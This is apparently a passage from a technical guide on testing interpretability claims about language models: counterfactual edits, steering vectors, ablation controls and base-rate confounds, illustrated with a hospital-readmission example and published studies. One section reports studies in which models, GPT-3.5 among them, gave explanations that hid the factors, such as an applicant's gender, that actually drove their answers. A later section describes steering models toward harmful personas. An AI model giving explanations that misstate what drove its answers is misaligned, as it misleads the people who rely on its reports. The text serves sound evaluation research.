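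Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model reacted to race, gender and age. They report that GPT-4o and another language model, neither of which they had trained on the tasks, reacted less than the trained models, and they believe the cause is deliberate training against bias. That explanation is uncertain because GPT-4o also reacted less than any other model to "general weakness", a symptom, and reacted more than any other model to race in the violence task. The two models may also have reacted less because they were not trained on the artificial data and so had not learned its correlations.

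### Edited questions for language models

*Walk the Talk* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses edited questions to test whether language models explain their answers honestly. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, in 70% of trials. The swap therefore cut the younger applicant's chances from 74% to 30%. A woman with the younger applicant's profile was chosen only 4 points more often than a woman with the older applicant's. None of the model's explanations cited gender.

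Most nurses are women, so GPT-3.5's preference may reflect that base rate. The swap shows that gender affected the answers, but it doesn't show where the preference came from.

To apply this test to many questions, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and edit them one at a time. They collected 50 answers to every version. Their measure of a concept's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after and before an edit, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

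effect = Σ p_after(y) · log[p_after(y) / p_before(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. For the nursing example, it is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. To reduce noise, the researchers assumed that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size across questions. They then measured faithfulness as the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the model's explanations cited them.

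| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social bias | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. For GPT-3.5 on social bias, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

The divergence is never negative, so it is a poor way to find a base-rate confound. If editing severity moved every prediction toward "readmitted", the divergence would show a large effect but not its direction. The analyst should therefore also report how the probability of each answer changes.

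### Deleting a concept or replacing it

Matton and colleagues made some edits by changing a concept's value and others by deleting it. Deletion can fail when the model can infer the missing value from other details. For instance, if an analyst deletes a person's race but leaves the name, the model may guess the race from the name and give the same answer. The analyst would then conclude that race has no effect.

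The same thing can happen with the clinics. Suppose a model reads the clinic from the form's header, but infers it from severity when the header is missing. Without the header, it predicts the average risk for each severity group, which is 0.65 for severe patients and 0.25 for mild ones.

| Patient | Share of patients | Original prediction | Header deleted | Header replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
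| Severe at H | 45% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Mild at H | 5% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Severe at L | 5% | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Mild at L | 45% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Replacing the header changes every prediction by 0.50, but deleting it changes predictions by only 0.09 on average. Deletion can also distort the measured effect of severity, which has no effect on this model when records are complete. If an analyst removed the header from every record to try to eliminate the clinic's influence, and then edited severity, the predictions would change by 0.40 because the model would use severity as a proxy for the clinic.

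Something similar may have lowered the scores on the medical questions, where Matton and colleagues used only deletion. One question describes a young woman who "is noted to be anorexic", insists that she is fat and refuses meals. Deleting the statement about anorexia had an effect of 0.04 or less on every model, although every model's explanations always cited the eating disorder. The explanations may have been misleading, but as Matton and colleagues acknowledge, the models could also have inferred anorexia from the rest of the story. They chose deletion because it is hard to tell what a change in a medical value means, for example whether a slightly better measurement of heart function should affect the answer.

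Replacement is safer because it gives the model an explicit value, so the model doesn't have to infer one. The model may still be influenced by details that contradict the new value, such as a name that suggests a different race. Matton and colleagues suggest changing correlated concepts together as future work. For the clinics, the analyst would replace the header, the layout and the clinic's phone number in one edit.

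Deleting a concept may have side effects even when the deletion succeeds. Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale, where one asks for help with measurements, and asks who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that they could not tell. Deleting the men's wealth tests whether it matters that the question mentions wealth. After this edit, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often chose the man who needed help. A likely reason is that mentioning a social group triggers the models' training to avoid biased answers. Swapping the men's wealth instead tests whether it matters which man is rich. After the swap, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one.

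### Edits that change more than one thing

Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each set by hand and found errors in 6% of the social bias questions and 10% of the medical questions. In one case, GPT-4o deleted the word "man" but left "he" and "his" in the text. In another, it was supposed to swap only the races of a Black man and a White woman, but it also swapped their genders. When it removed one patient's vital signs, it also removed his body mass index.

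Matton and colleagues expect such errors to have little influence on their overall results. In a crossed test, however, the errors could look like a small effect. If 10% of the edits from mild to severe also changed the clinic's traces from L to H, the model that detects only the clinic would appear to have a severity effect of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. Testing more patients would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

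An automatic editor may make this kind of error systematically. Goyal and colleagues edited images with a generative model trained on the same data as the classifier. They warn that the model can learn the same correlations as the classifier and, for example, add cars when asked to add bicycles. An editor trained on data in which most severe patients come from H might likewise write new severe records in H's style. Telling a language model to keep the clinic unchanged helps only if the analyst knows which details reveal the clinic.

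The generator's estimates were often good, but they depended on how the researchers used it. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the true effect of colour was 0.58. Generating both images of each pair from scratch gave 0.59, but starting from a real image and generating only its recoloured version gave 0.30. When 99% of horizontal bars and 50% of vertical bars were red, the true effect was 0.39, and the two methods gave 0.44 and 0.04 respectively. The true effect was unknown for photographs of faces, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with those from another image generator. The estimates broadly agreed, but this is weaker evidence because both generators could have learned the same correlations.

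Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. Editing something that must matter, such as the label itself, should have a large effect, and editing something that cannot matter should have an effect close to zero. For the second check, they used a label assigned by coin toss and measured an effect of 0.003. But a coin toss is unrelated to everything else in the image, so a generator could pass this check and still fail to separate two correlated concepts.

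A stricter check for the clinics would use a model known not to use severity. The analyst trains a classifier to predict the clinic from the whole record and assigns a risk of 0.70 when it predicts H and 0.20 when it predicts L. The analyst then compares the risks before and after the severity edits, using records from one clinic at a time. Any change beyond the classifier's own errors means that the edits altered the clinic's traces. The check can't detect changes to traces that the classifier didn't learn to recognise.

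### Combinations that hardly exist

Goyal and colleagues note that some concepts can't be changed independently of each other. An analyst can't make a photograph show both day and night, or change the symptoms that brought a patient in without also changing the reason for the visit. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o listed such overlapping concepts separately in 2 of the 15 questions they inspected from each set.

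Other combinations are possible but implausible. If L has no intensive care unit, a record from L that describes a week in intensive care is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model scores actual patients. The analyst can check the edited records against the few real patients in the rare groups. If the model gives an average risk of 0.20 to real severe patients at L but 0.45 to mild patients from L whose records the analyst has made severe, the edits are probably adding something besides severity. The two groups could also differ in age or in other illnesses, so the analyst should match them on these before attributing the difference to the edits.

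## Testing steering and ablation against a plain shift in answers

Suppose the analyst builds a new "severe illness" vector from matched patients, and steering along it makes the predictions more accurate. The vector may still do no more than push the model toward the answer "readmitted". The analyst can look for such a push in four ways:

1. Add a constant to the model's score for "readmitted", without using the vector, and compare the results.
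2. Apply the vector to cases that the model already gets right and where the other answer is correct.
3. Ask unrelated questions that have the same possible answers.
4. Report the effects separately for each correct answer and for individual examples.

### Adding a constant instead of the vector

A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. It exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. With two possible answers, the log-odds of "readmitted" are therefore its logit minus the logit of "not readmitted". Adding a constant to the "readmitted" logit adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds, which is a prior shift.

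Steering near the end of the model can have the same effect. In its last step, the model multiplies the final activation h by a fixed vector w for each word to get that word's logit. If steering adds αv to h, the log-odds change by

α v · (w_readmitted − w_not-readmitted)

which contains nothing about the patient. (Most models rescale h just before this step, so the real change varies a little.) If the analyst steers at an earlier layer, the later layers may produce an effect that depends on the record, so the analyst has to measure how close it is to a constant.

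For a fair comparison, the model should predict readmission equally often under both interventions. In the earlier example, a constant of 2.23 led the model to predict readmission for 90 of 100 patients who return and 50 of 100 who don't, an accuracy of 70%. Suppose steering also produces 140 predictions of readmission, but for 98 patients who return and 42 who don't. Accuracy is then 78%, and the constant can't account for the extra 8 points.

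The clinic still could. Suppose half the patients come from clinic H and half from clinic L, and a vector adds 2.23 to the log-odds of patients at H and nothing at L.

| Intervention | Accuracy at H | Accuracy at L | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 84% | 76.5% |
| Constant of 2.23 for everyone | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| Vector | 78% | 84% | 81% |
| Constant of 2.23 at H only | 78% | 84% | 81% |

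No single constant gets above 76.5%, so the vector beats every single constant even though it has no information about severity. A separate constant for each clinic matches the vector exactly. The analyst should therefore fit one constant per population before concluding that the vector does more than those constants do.

### A vector that seemed to repair a model's logic

Yuan and Vlachos compared a steering vector with a constant in their study of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the small language model that always answered "entailment". The study's test items followed four rules.

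| Example | Correct label | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice | Entailment | 9,374 | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Charlie, so Alice is taller than Charlie | Entailment | 2,053 | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice | Contradiction | 2,869 | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, so Alice is next to Charlie | Contradiction | 2,088 | 0% |

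The last label is debatable. Three people at a small round table all sit next to each other, so the conclusion doesn't follow but doesn't conflict with the premises either.

Of the 18 models that Yuan and Vlachos tested, 12 recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions. Five of those 12 also recognised fewer than 10% of entailments, so their problem was not specific to contradictions.

To repair Llama, the researchers subtracted its average activation on failures from its average on successes, at layer 13 of 16. They rescaled the result to a length of 1.5 and added it to the activations while the model wrote its answer.

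This vector has the same weakness as one built from unmatched patients. Suppose the activations contain r when the model has applied the rule correctly and ℓ when it is about to answer "contradiction". On a contradiction item, the model succeeds only if it answers "contradiction", so

success − failure = r + ℓ

If the model never applies the rule, r is zero and the vector is just the direction for the answer "contradiction". The confound here is the model's tendency to give one label, not the base rate of a population.

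The paper gives two accounts of the examples used to build the vector. In one, the successes are almost all entailment items and the failures are almost all contradiction items. In the other, the successes are 100 contradiction items that the model got right with worked examples in the prompt, and the failures are 100 contradiction items that it got wrong. The second account fits the results better, because the vector pushed the model toward "contradiction", and subtracting contradiction items from entailment items should not do that. But under the second account, the vector may partly encode the presence of worked examples.

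At first, Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to the two rules the model had failed. Accuracy rose to 100%, and the other rules were necessarily unaffected. This result is much weaker than it looks, because the researchers supplied the answer when they chose where to apply the vector. Every correct answer for those two rules is "contradiction", so a program that always printed "contradiction" would also score 100%.

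### Cases where the other answer is correct

The main test was to apply the same vector to the two rules the model already handled. A vector that repaired the model's logic should do no harm there, while a push toward "contradiction" should produce errors. Yuan and Vlachos call this cross-rule transfer, and it has four steps:

1. Find the rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
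2. Apply the vector to every item for those rules, with no filter.
3. Measure the accuracy and count how often the model now wrongly gives the label that the vector was meant to restore. Use McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, classify the intervention as a genuine repair. If it falls significantly and most errors are the restored label, classify it as a label bias.

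In a sample of 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and false contradictions rose from 2 to 298. Five samples gave nearly the same result. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, lowered accuracy to 44.2%. A vector built from the model's failures on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentences, lowered accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4% on the items the model had handled well.

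Random vectors of the same length did not change the model's answers. That control matters because almost any disturbance lowers the score on items a model already gets right.

The fourth step is too weak a test, because a plain shift can pass it. Suppose "entailment" leads by 1 in log-odds on the contradiction items and by 5 on the entailment items. Adding 3 to the log-odds of "contradiction" corrects every answer in the first group and changes none in the second. The intervention would count as a genuine repair even though it shifts every item by the same amount. Reporting the change in log-odds as well as the accuracy would show that the shift is uniform.

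Something similar may have happened at lower steering strengths. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the entailments. But their table lists 100% accuracy at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a sharp drop at 1.5, the strength they chose. In an appendix, they describe the 100% scores as results on contradiction items, but the same column starts at 69.6% without steering, which is the model's accuracy on all items. If the scores cover all items, a weaker vector corrected every error. That correction might still have been a plain shift in answers, but only if the model's log-odds already separated entailments from contradictions and its cut-off was in the wrong place.

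An analyst applying the test to the clinics also needs to consider what the vector is supposed to do. In the earlier example, after a constant shift, the model still clears only 50 of every 90 patients it had rightly cleared. That would count against a vector that supposedly helps the model weigh evidence better, but not against one that supposedly makes a patient look severely ill, because such a vector should raise the model's risk estimates for patients with mild illness.

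### The other controls

Yuan and Vlachos ran four further controls. In the first, instead of applying the vector, they added a constant 3.0 to the label's logit, which multiplies the label's odds by about 20. They chose 3.0 to match the average effect of steering. On three other reasoning tests, the vector and the constant gave identical accuracies, but this was guaranteed because both made Llama answer "contradiction" to every question.

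The full benchmark is more informative because neither intervention changed every answer there. Accuracy was 68.3% with either one. If the model got all the contradictions right, it must have got about 55% of the entailment items right, which doesn't match the 40.4% from the samples of 500.

For the second control, they shuffled the success and failure labels before building the vector. The shuffled vector also "repaired" every contradiction item. They attribute this to success and label being so closely linked that the vector still points along the label direction. But a full shuffle should give both groups the same mix of items, so their averages should differ only by chance. Rescaling that difference to a fixed length could produce a strong push toward either label, along whichever direction varies most. Repeating the shuffle many times would show whether the push changes sign.

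The third control transferred Llama's vector to a larger model, Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, using a linear map fitted to the two models' activations on the same texts. Qwen's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, but stayed at 6.2% with a random map. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the two models represent labels in similar ways. The result fits that conclusion, but such a map might also transfer a direction that represented the logic itself.

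In the fourth test, they steered at layer 2 instead of layer 13. Accuracy rose by only 15.4 points, and 3,465 correct answers became wrong. So the vector works best near the output, where the model selects a word.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative than any of these. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering corrected every contradiction item when applied only while the model wrote the label, and none when applied only while it wrote the reasoning.

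### Proposed repairs and what remains uncertain

Yuan and Vlachos suggest three ways to build a better vector but test none of them. The first is to balance the successes and failures by class. On entailment items the model succeeds by not answering "contradiction", so the difference there is r − ℓ. Averaging it with r + ℓ leaves r. Finding enough failures is difficult, since Llama got only about 31 of 11,427 entailment items wrong.

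Another option is to remove the vector's component along the difference between the two labels' output vectors, but later layers could still convert the remainder into a preference for one label. The last suggestion is to swap the labels in the training examples, so that a given answer no longer correlates with success.

The researchers also recommend reporting the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference between the labels' output vectors. They did not measure this for their own steering vector, so the claim that it points along the label direction is based on the model's behaviour.

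Only Llama went through the full cross-rule test. Without steering, Qwen got only 45.2% of the entailment items right, far below the 95% threshold. Steering with its own vector raised this to 74.2% by cutting false contradictions from 270 to 129. Yuan and Vlachos present this as a comparison, not a valid test, and take it to mean that Qwen's vector pushes toward "entailment". That interpretation is hard to reconcile with their finding that Qwen's vector raised accuracy on contradiction items to 100%.

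### Unrelated questions with the same answers

Researchers who alter a model often check for side effects by asking it general-knowledge questions. Yuan and Vlachos point out that such questions can't reveal a label bias if the label is never a possible answer. For example, "contradiction" is not a possible answer to a question that asks for a capital city.

One steering claim has passed a suitable check. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. For each of 50 words, he built a vector by subtracting the average activations for other words from that word's activations. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right word in about 20% of trials. It made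 no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

A general push toward "yes" probably doesn't explain the result, because the same vectors did not raise the share of "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no".

If the model would report a thought 1% of the time without an injection, a uniform push toward "yes" would have to add 3.2 to the log-odds to raise that rate to 20%. On a control question that the model wrongly answers "yes" 5% of the time, the same push would raise the rate to 57%, which would be easy to detect. But if the model answered "yes" only 0.1% of the time, the push would raise the rate to just 2.4%, which could be missed. The best control questions are therefore ones that the model sometimes gets wrong.

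The check is worse at ruling out a small push toward "yes". When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. That rise adds 1.1 to the log-odds. The same increase would turn 1% into about 3%, so a push of that size can't explain the main result.

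Naming the right word is not enough to show detection, because the vector makes the model more likely to mention that word anyway. The model might have answered "yes" only because that answer let it mention the word. To test this, Lindsey told the model it could discuss any concept if it detected no injection. The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

Steering can also produce a large gain by correcting the answer format, without pushing the model toward a particular label. Yuan and Vlachos steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, which had seldom answered in the required form. Its score rose from 0% to 100% on 100 questions about family relations, 50 for each label. The unsteered model scored only 12% even when they searched its replies for either label. The steered model gave both labels, whereas a push toward one label would have scored about 50%. This counts against their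 conclusion that the vector forced the model to print a label that happened to be correct. The vector may have helped the model finish an answer it could already work out.

### Effects by class and by example

Llama's results on the three other reasoning tests show why overall accuracy is not enough. Each test had 100 questions.

| Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
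|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Positions of objects | 71% | 29% | 29 | 71 |
| Deduction | 54% | 46% | 46 | 54 |

On the first test, every answer changed but accuracy stayed the same. A table of accuracy by correct label would have shown it falling from 100% to zero for one label and rising from zero to 100% for the other.

An intervention can also have an average effect without changing any answers. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, removing the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) changed the average logit by −0.17 but changed none of the 147 answers.

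Averages can also hide examples that move the wrong way, as the mixed population of H and L patients showed. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such examples in 40 sets of questions about traits such as a willingness to be corrected. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which are now old models. Each question had two options, A and B, one of which showed the trait. For each question, they measured

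m = logit(option with the trait) − logit(other option)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. Its slope is the question's steerability. A negative slope means that steering toward the trait makes the model less likely to choose it. In several of the sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

The effect of steering varied partly because of how the option with the trait was labelled. In some sets, steering worked better when that option was A, and in others when it was B. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", it generally worked better when "Yes" showed the trait. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had randomised which option showed the trait when they built the vectors.

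Suppose steering adds t to m through the trait and also favours the letter A by b. The change in m is then t + b when A shows the trait and t − b when B does. With t = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the changes are +0.8 and −0.2. The mean is +0.3, so the vector appears to work, but m falls on the half of the questions where B shows the trait. If the changes are averaged separately for questions where A shows the trait and questions where B does, t is half the sum of the two averages and b is half their difference.

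The option letter explained much of the variation in some sets and little in others. The model's tendency to favor one letter is not a base rate, but an analyst could use the same calculation for the clinics by asking about each patient twice, once with "readmitted" as option A and once with it as option B.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied what distinguishes the sets of questions where steering works, using 36 of the sets and the smaller of the two models. On average, steering moved the answers to about a third of the questions in a set the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. They also built the vectors from seven styles of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. No style was clearly the best, even though vectors built from the same questions in different styles had cosine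 similarities as low as 0.07.

Steering tended to be more reliable when the difference between each pair of activations, with and without the trait, pointed closer to the direction of the final vector. It also tended to be more reliable when the two groups of activations were better separated along that vector, measured by the same d′ that Zhou used for the damaged buildings. Braun and colleagues caution that they tested only one model and only multiple-choice questions.

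Neither measurement shows what the vector represents. Suppose the activations encode only the clinic, and the analyst pairs severe patients with mild ones at random. In 81% of pairs, the severe patient comes from H and the mild one from L, so the difference between their activations points exactly along the "severe illness" vector. It points the opposite way in only 1% of pairs. The vector would look very reliable, but steering with it would consistently change the encoded clinic rather than severity.

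### Separating a shift from lost information in ablation

Ablation can also shift the answers. Suppose a component adds 2.23 to the log-odds of readmission for patients at H and nothing for patients at L. The analyst can remove the component by setting its output to zero or to its average over all patients.

| | Risk at H | Risk at L | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 70% | 20% | 45% |
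| Output set to zero | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Output set to its average | 43% | 43% | 43% |

Both methods remove all information about the clinic. Setting the output to zero also lowers the average log-odds by 1.12, so the average risk falls by 25 percentage points. An analyst who measured only that fall might conclude that the component carries strong evidence of illness. Replacing the output with its average avoids most of the shift, provided the analyst calculates the average on the same mix of patients. If the average came from H alone, it would be 2.23, and the ablation would raise everyone's risk to 70%.

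The analyst can also set the output to zero and add a constant of 1.12 back to the log-odds. If this restores the original accuracy, the ablation had lowered accuracy only by shifting the model's answers. In this example the constant does not restore it, because the model can no longer distinguish the clinics.

### Dates and the comparison of 9.11 with 9.9

The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. One explanation is that it treats the numbers partly as dates, since 11 September comes after 9 September. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which Meng and colleagues found that date-related neurons mediate these errors and that suppressing those neurons corrects the errors.

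Huang and colleagues trained one network to summarise the model's activations as a short list of concepts, and a language model to answer questions about the list. When they asked which non-numerical concepts the model was using during such comparisons, the answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases.

This supports the claim that the activations contain information about dates, but not the claim that this information causes the errors. The question also excluded numerical concepts, which made "dates" a more likely reply. The figures would be more informative next to the same figures for comparisons the model gets right.

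The causal claim depends on the suppression experiment. Huang and colleagues describe its result in one sentence, without giving the size of the improvement or the controls. Their summary doesn't show whether Meng and colleagues ruled out a plain shift, but it also gives no reason to think that a shift produced the result. The same checks would show whether one did.

If the test contained only pairs like 9.9 and 9.11, in which the number with fewer digits is larger, any shift toward the shorter number would correct the errors and could look like a repair. The analyst needs pairs for which a shift and a repair would produce different answers.

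| Pair | Correct answer | Later date | Larger whole number after the point | Result of a push toward the shorter number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 and 9.11 | 9.9 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.9 |
| 9.1 and 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.1 |
| 9.9 and 9.45 | 9.9 | No such date | 9.45 | 9.9 |

The second pair tests cases where the other answer is correct. If suppressing the neurons corrects the first pair and leaves the second right, suppression is unlikely to be pushing the model strongly toward the shorter number. The analyst should also add a constant to the logit of the shorter number, to see whether that works as well as suppression on both pairs, and should present every pair in both orders, in case suppression pushes the model toward the first or second number mentioned.

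The third pair, 9.9 and 9.45, helps test a rival explanation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the way models divide text into pieces. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it may compare 11 with 9. If this is right, the model should also get the third pair wrong, even though 9.45 can't be a date. If suppressing the date neurons corrected that pair too, they would probably be doing something more general than representing dates. The two explanations are compatible, since the piece "11" after "9." may activate the date neurons.

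Suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether any disturbance helps. Replacing the date neurons' outputs with their averages, instead of zero, would reduce the chance of a general shift in answers. If the neurons represent dates, suppressing them should make the model worse at questions such as which of two days comes later.

The wording of the prompt needs to vary as well. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates whether the same model's error on 9.8 and 9.11 depends on the prompt's format, using prompts that ask the same question with and without "Q:" in front. If the format determines whether the error occurs, an intervention could appear to fix the comparison by changing how the model responds to the format. The analyst should therefore test the suppression separately in each format and report how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers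 became wrong.

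## Deciding whether the base rate is a confound or the model's own reason

Suppose the analyst finds from these checks that the model predicts readmission from traces of the clinic. The base rate was a confound for the claim that the model uses severity, but it is the finding for the claim that the model uses the clinic. "Clinic" is a faithful explanation of the model, meaning that it names what the predictions depend on. "Severity" is a false explanation of the model, and neither concept explains why patients return to hospital.

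### Claims about the model, the world and control

A manager who took "clinic" as the reason for readmissions might close H and send its patients to L. The model would then predict a 20% risk for them, because their records would have L's layout. But if they return because they have little care at home, 70% will still return. A better treatment for severe illness might prevent many readmissions without changing any of the model's predictions.

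An analyst can show that a vector raises the predicted risk without knowing what the vector represents. The table below uses the "severe illness" vector from unmatched patients, which added 1.79 to every patient's log-odds.

| Claim | Subject | Evidence that would support it | Verdict when the model detects only the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the clinic | Model | Predictions change when the analyst edits the clinic's traces and holds severity fixed | True |
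| The model uses severity | Model | Predictions change when the analyst edits severity and holds the clinic's traces fixed | False |
| Severe illness causes readmission | World | A trial of a treatment, or patient data adjusted for the population | The model can't settle it |
| Treatment at H causes readmission | World | Outcomes of similar patients at the two clinics | The model can't settle it |
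| Adding the vector raises predicted risk | Control | Higher risks for new patients, reported by clinic | True: 70% to 93% at H, 20% to 60% at L |
| Adding the vector makes predictions more accurate | Control | Higher accuracy for new patients from the population where the model will be used | False: no change at H, 80% to 20% at L |

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the estimand, the quantity that would answer the research question, before choosing a method. They also recommend asking which hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, a set they call an equivalence class. For instance, every record from H has both H's layout and H's phone number. If replacing both changes the prediction, the model uses at least one of them, so "clinic" is a fair name for the cause. To claim that the model uses the layout, the analyst would have to edit the layout alone.

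The model's risks are accurate on average, since 70% of the patients it gives a 70% risk return. But this accuracy depends on the link between the records and the clinics. If L adopted H's form, the model might start giving L's patients a 70% risk, even though their health had not changed.

### Steering as a change of prior

The tests in the previous section treat a constant change in log-odds as a warning sign. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that steering normally produces such a change. They define a language model's belief in a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, as the probability of c, given a prompt x, that the model's answers imply. Their derivation has four steps.

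1. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of c are the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio of the prompt.
2. Assume that the activations v are a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the amount β of that concept present, and that the directions are nearly at right angles.
3. Assume also that a logistic classifier pointing along the concept's own direction, d, can read the belief from the activations. The log-odds of c are then a·β(v) + b, where b is a constant and a depends on the length of d.
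4. Steering adds m·d to the activations. This raises β by m and leaves the other concepts almost unchanged, so the new log-odds are a·β(v) + b + a·m.

The added term, a·m, does not depend on v, so it is the same for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues assign it to the prior because the prior is also the same for every prompt.

That assignment is partly a matter of bookkeeping. A sentence added to every prompt could also raise the log-odds by the same amount each time, and most people would call the sentence evidence. The full equation in fact contains such a term:

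log-odds of the concept = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of worked examples in the prompt, each showing an answer that fits the persona. The constant γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each additional example count for less. Both steering and examples therefore add an amount that does not depend on the final question. The examples are evidence about which persona to adopt, not about the subject of the question.

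The equation also gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples. Steering with a·m = 2 reduces this to 4, and steering the other way with a·m = −1 raises it to 25. A small change in steering can therefore suddenly change the model's behaviour if the prompt is already close to the crossover.

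### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues used sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The five main sets concern psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength from −10 to 10. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They fitted the four constants to 725 of these averages for each model and question set, leaving out the strongest steering.

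To test the fit, they repeatedly held out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the results from the rest.

| Model and task | Correlation between predicted and measured probabilities | Correlation for the crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | not stated |
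| Personas that models already favour, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not stated |
| Financial sentences with swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | not stated |

This is a good fit for four constants, and the crossover point is hard to predict. But most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths used in the fitting, so the test mainly shows that the curve is smooth. A correlation can also be high even when the predictions are consistently too high or too low.

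The larger difficulty is that the derivation applies to every prompt, while the fit applies to averages. If steering added the same amount to every question's log-odds, no question would move the wrong way. Yet Braun and colleagues found that, in sets of questions about similar traits, about a third of the questions did. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than the raw data. The equation could describe the average well even if many individual questions departed from it.

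For Llama-3.1-8B, the equation held only for steering strengths up to 3 on the three harmful personas and up to 1.5 on the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer drifted back to 50%, even after many examples. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct.

There is also some evidence that a steering vector is not the concept's own direction. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, took steering vectors for 950 concepts and checked whether a sparse autoencoder would break them down into features for the same concepts. The right feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. That test depends on the autoencoder having found the right features. Bigelow and colleagues accept that their vectors are not the true concept directions, so they estimate *a* from the results instead of calculating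 it.

### A real shift in belief is not new evidence

In the persona questions, the matching answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. Steering that only pushed the model toward "yes" would raise the probability of the matching answer on one half and lower it on the other. A preference for a word therefore does not easily explain the effect of steering on the average, unlike the push toward "contradiction" that Yuan and Vlachos found. If the account is right, the constant is part of the model's belief in the persona, and the answers change because they depend on that belief.

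The same distinction matters for the clinics. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient is severely ill, then uses it to predict readmission by taking a weighted average of a 70% risk for severe illness and a 20% risk for mild illness. A vector adds 2.23 to the model's log-odds of *severe illness*.

| Estimated chance of severe illness | After steering | Risk of readmission | After steering | Change in log-odds of readmission |
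|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 23% | 36% | +0.68 |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 65% | +0.83 |
| 95% | 99% | 68% | 70% | +0.10 |

Adding a constant to the answer "readmitted" would have changed all three log-odds equally, so an analyst who compared the vector with such a constant would correctly conclude that the vector does something else. It changes the model's estimate of severity. This effect is real and may be what someone who wants to control the model needs. But the record contains no new information about the patient, so it would be a mistake to report higher accuracy after steering as a sign that the model was using new evidence or reasoning better.

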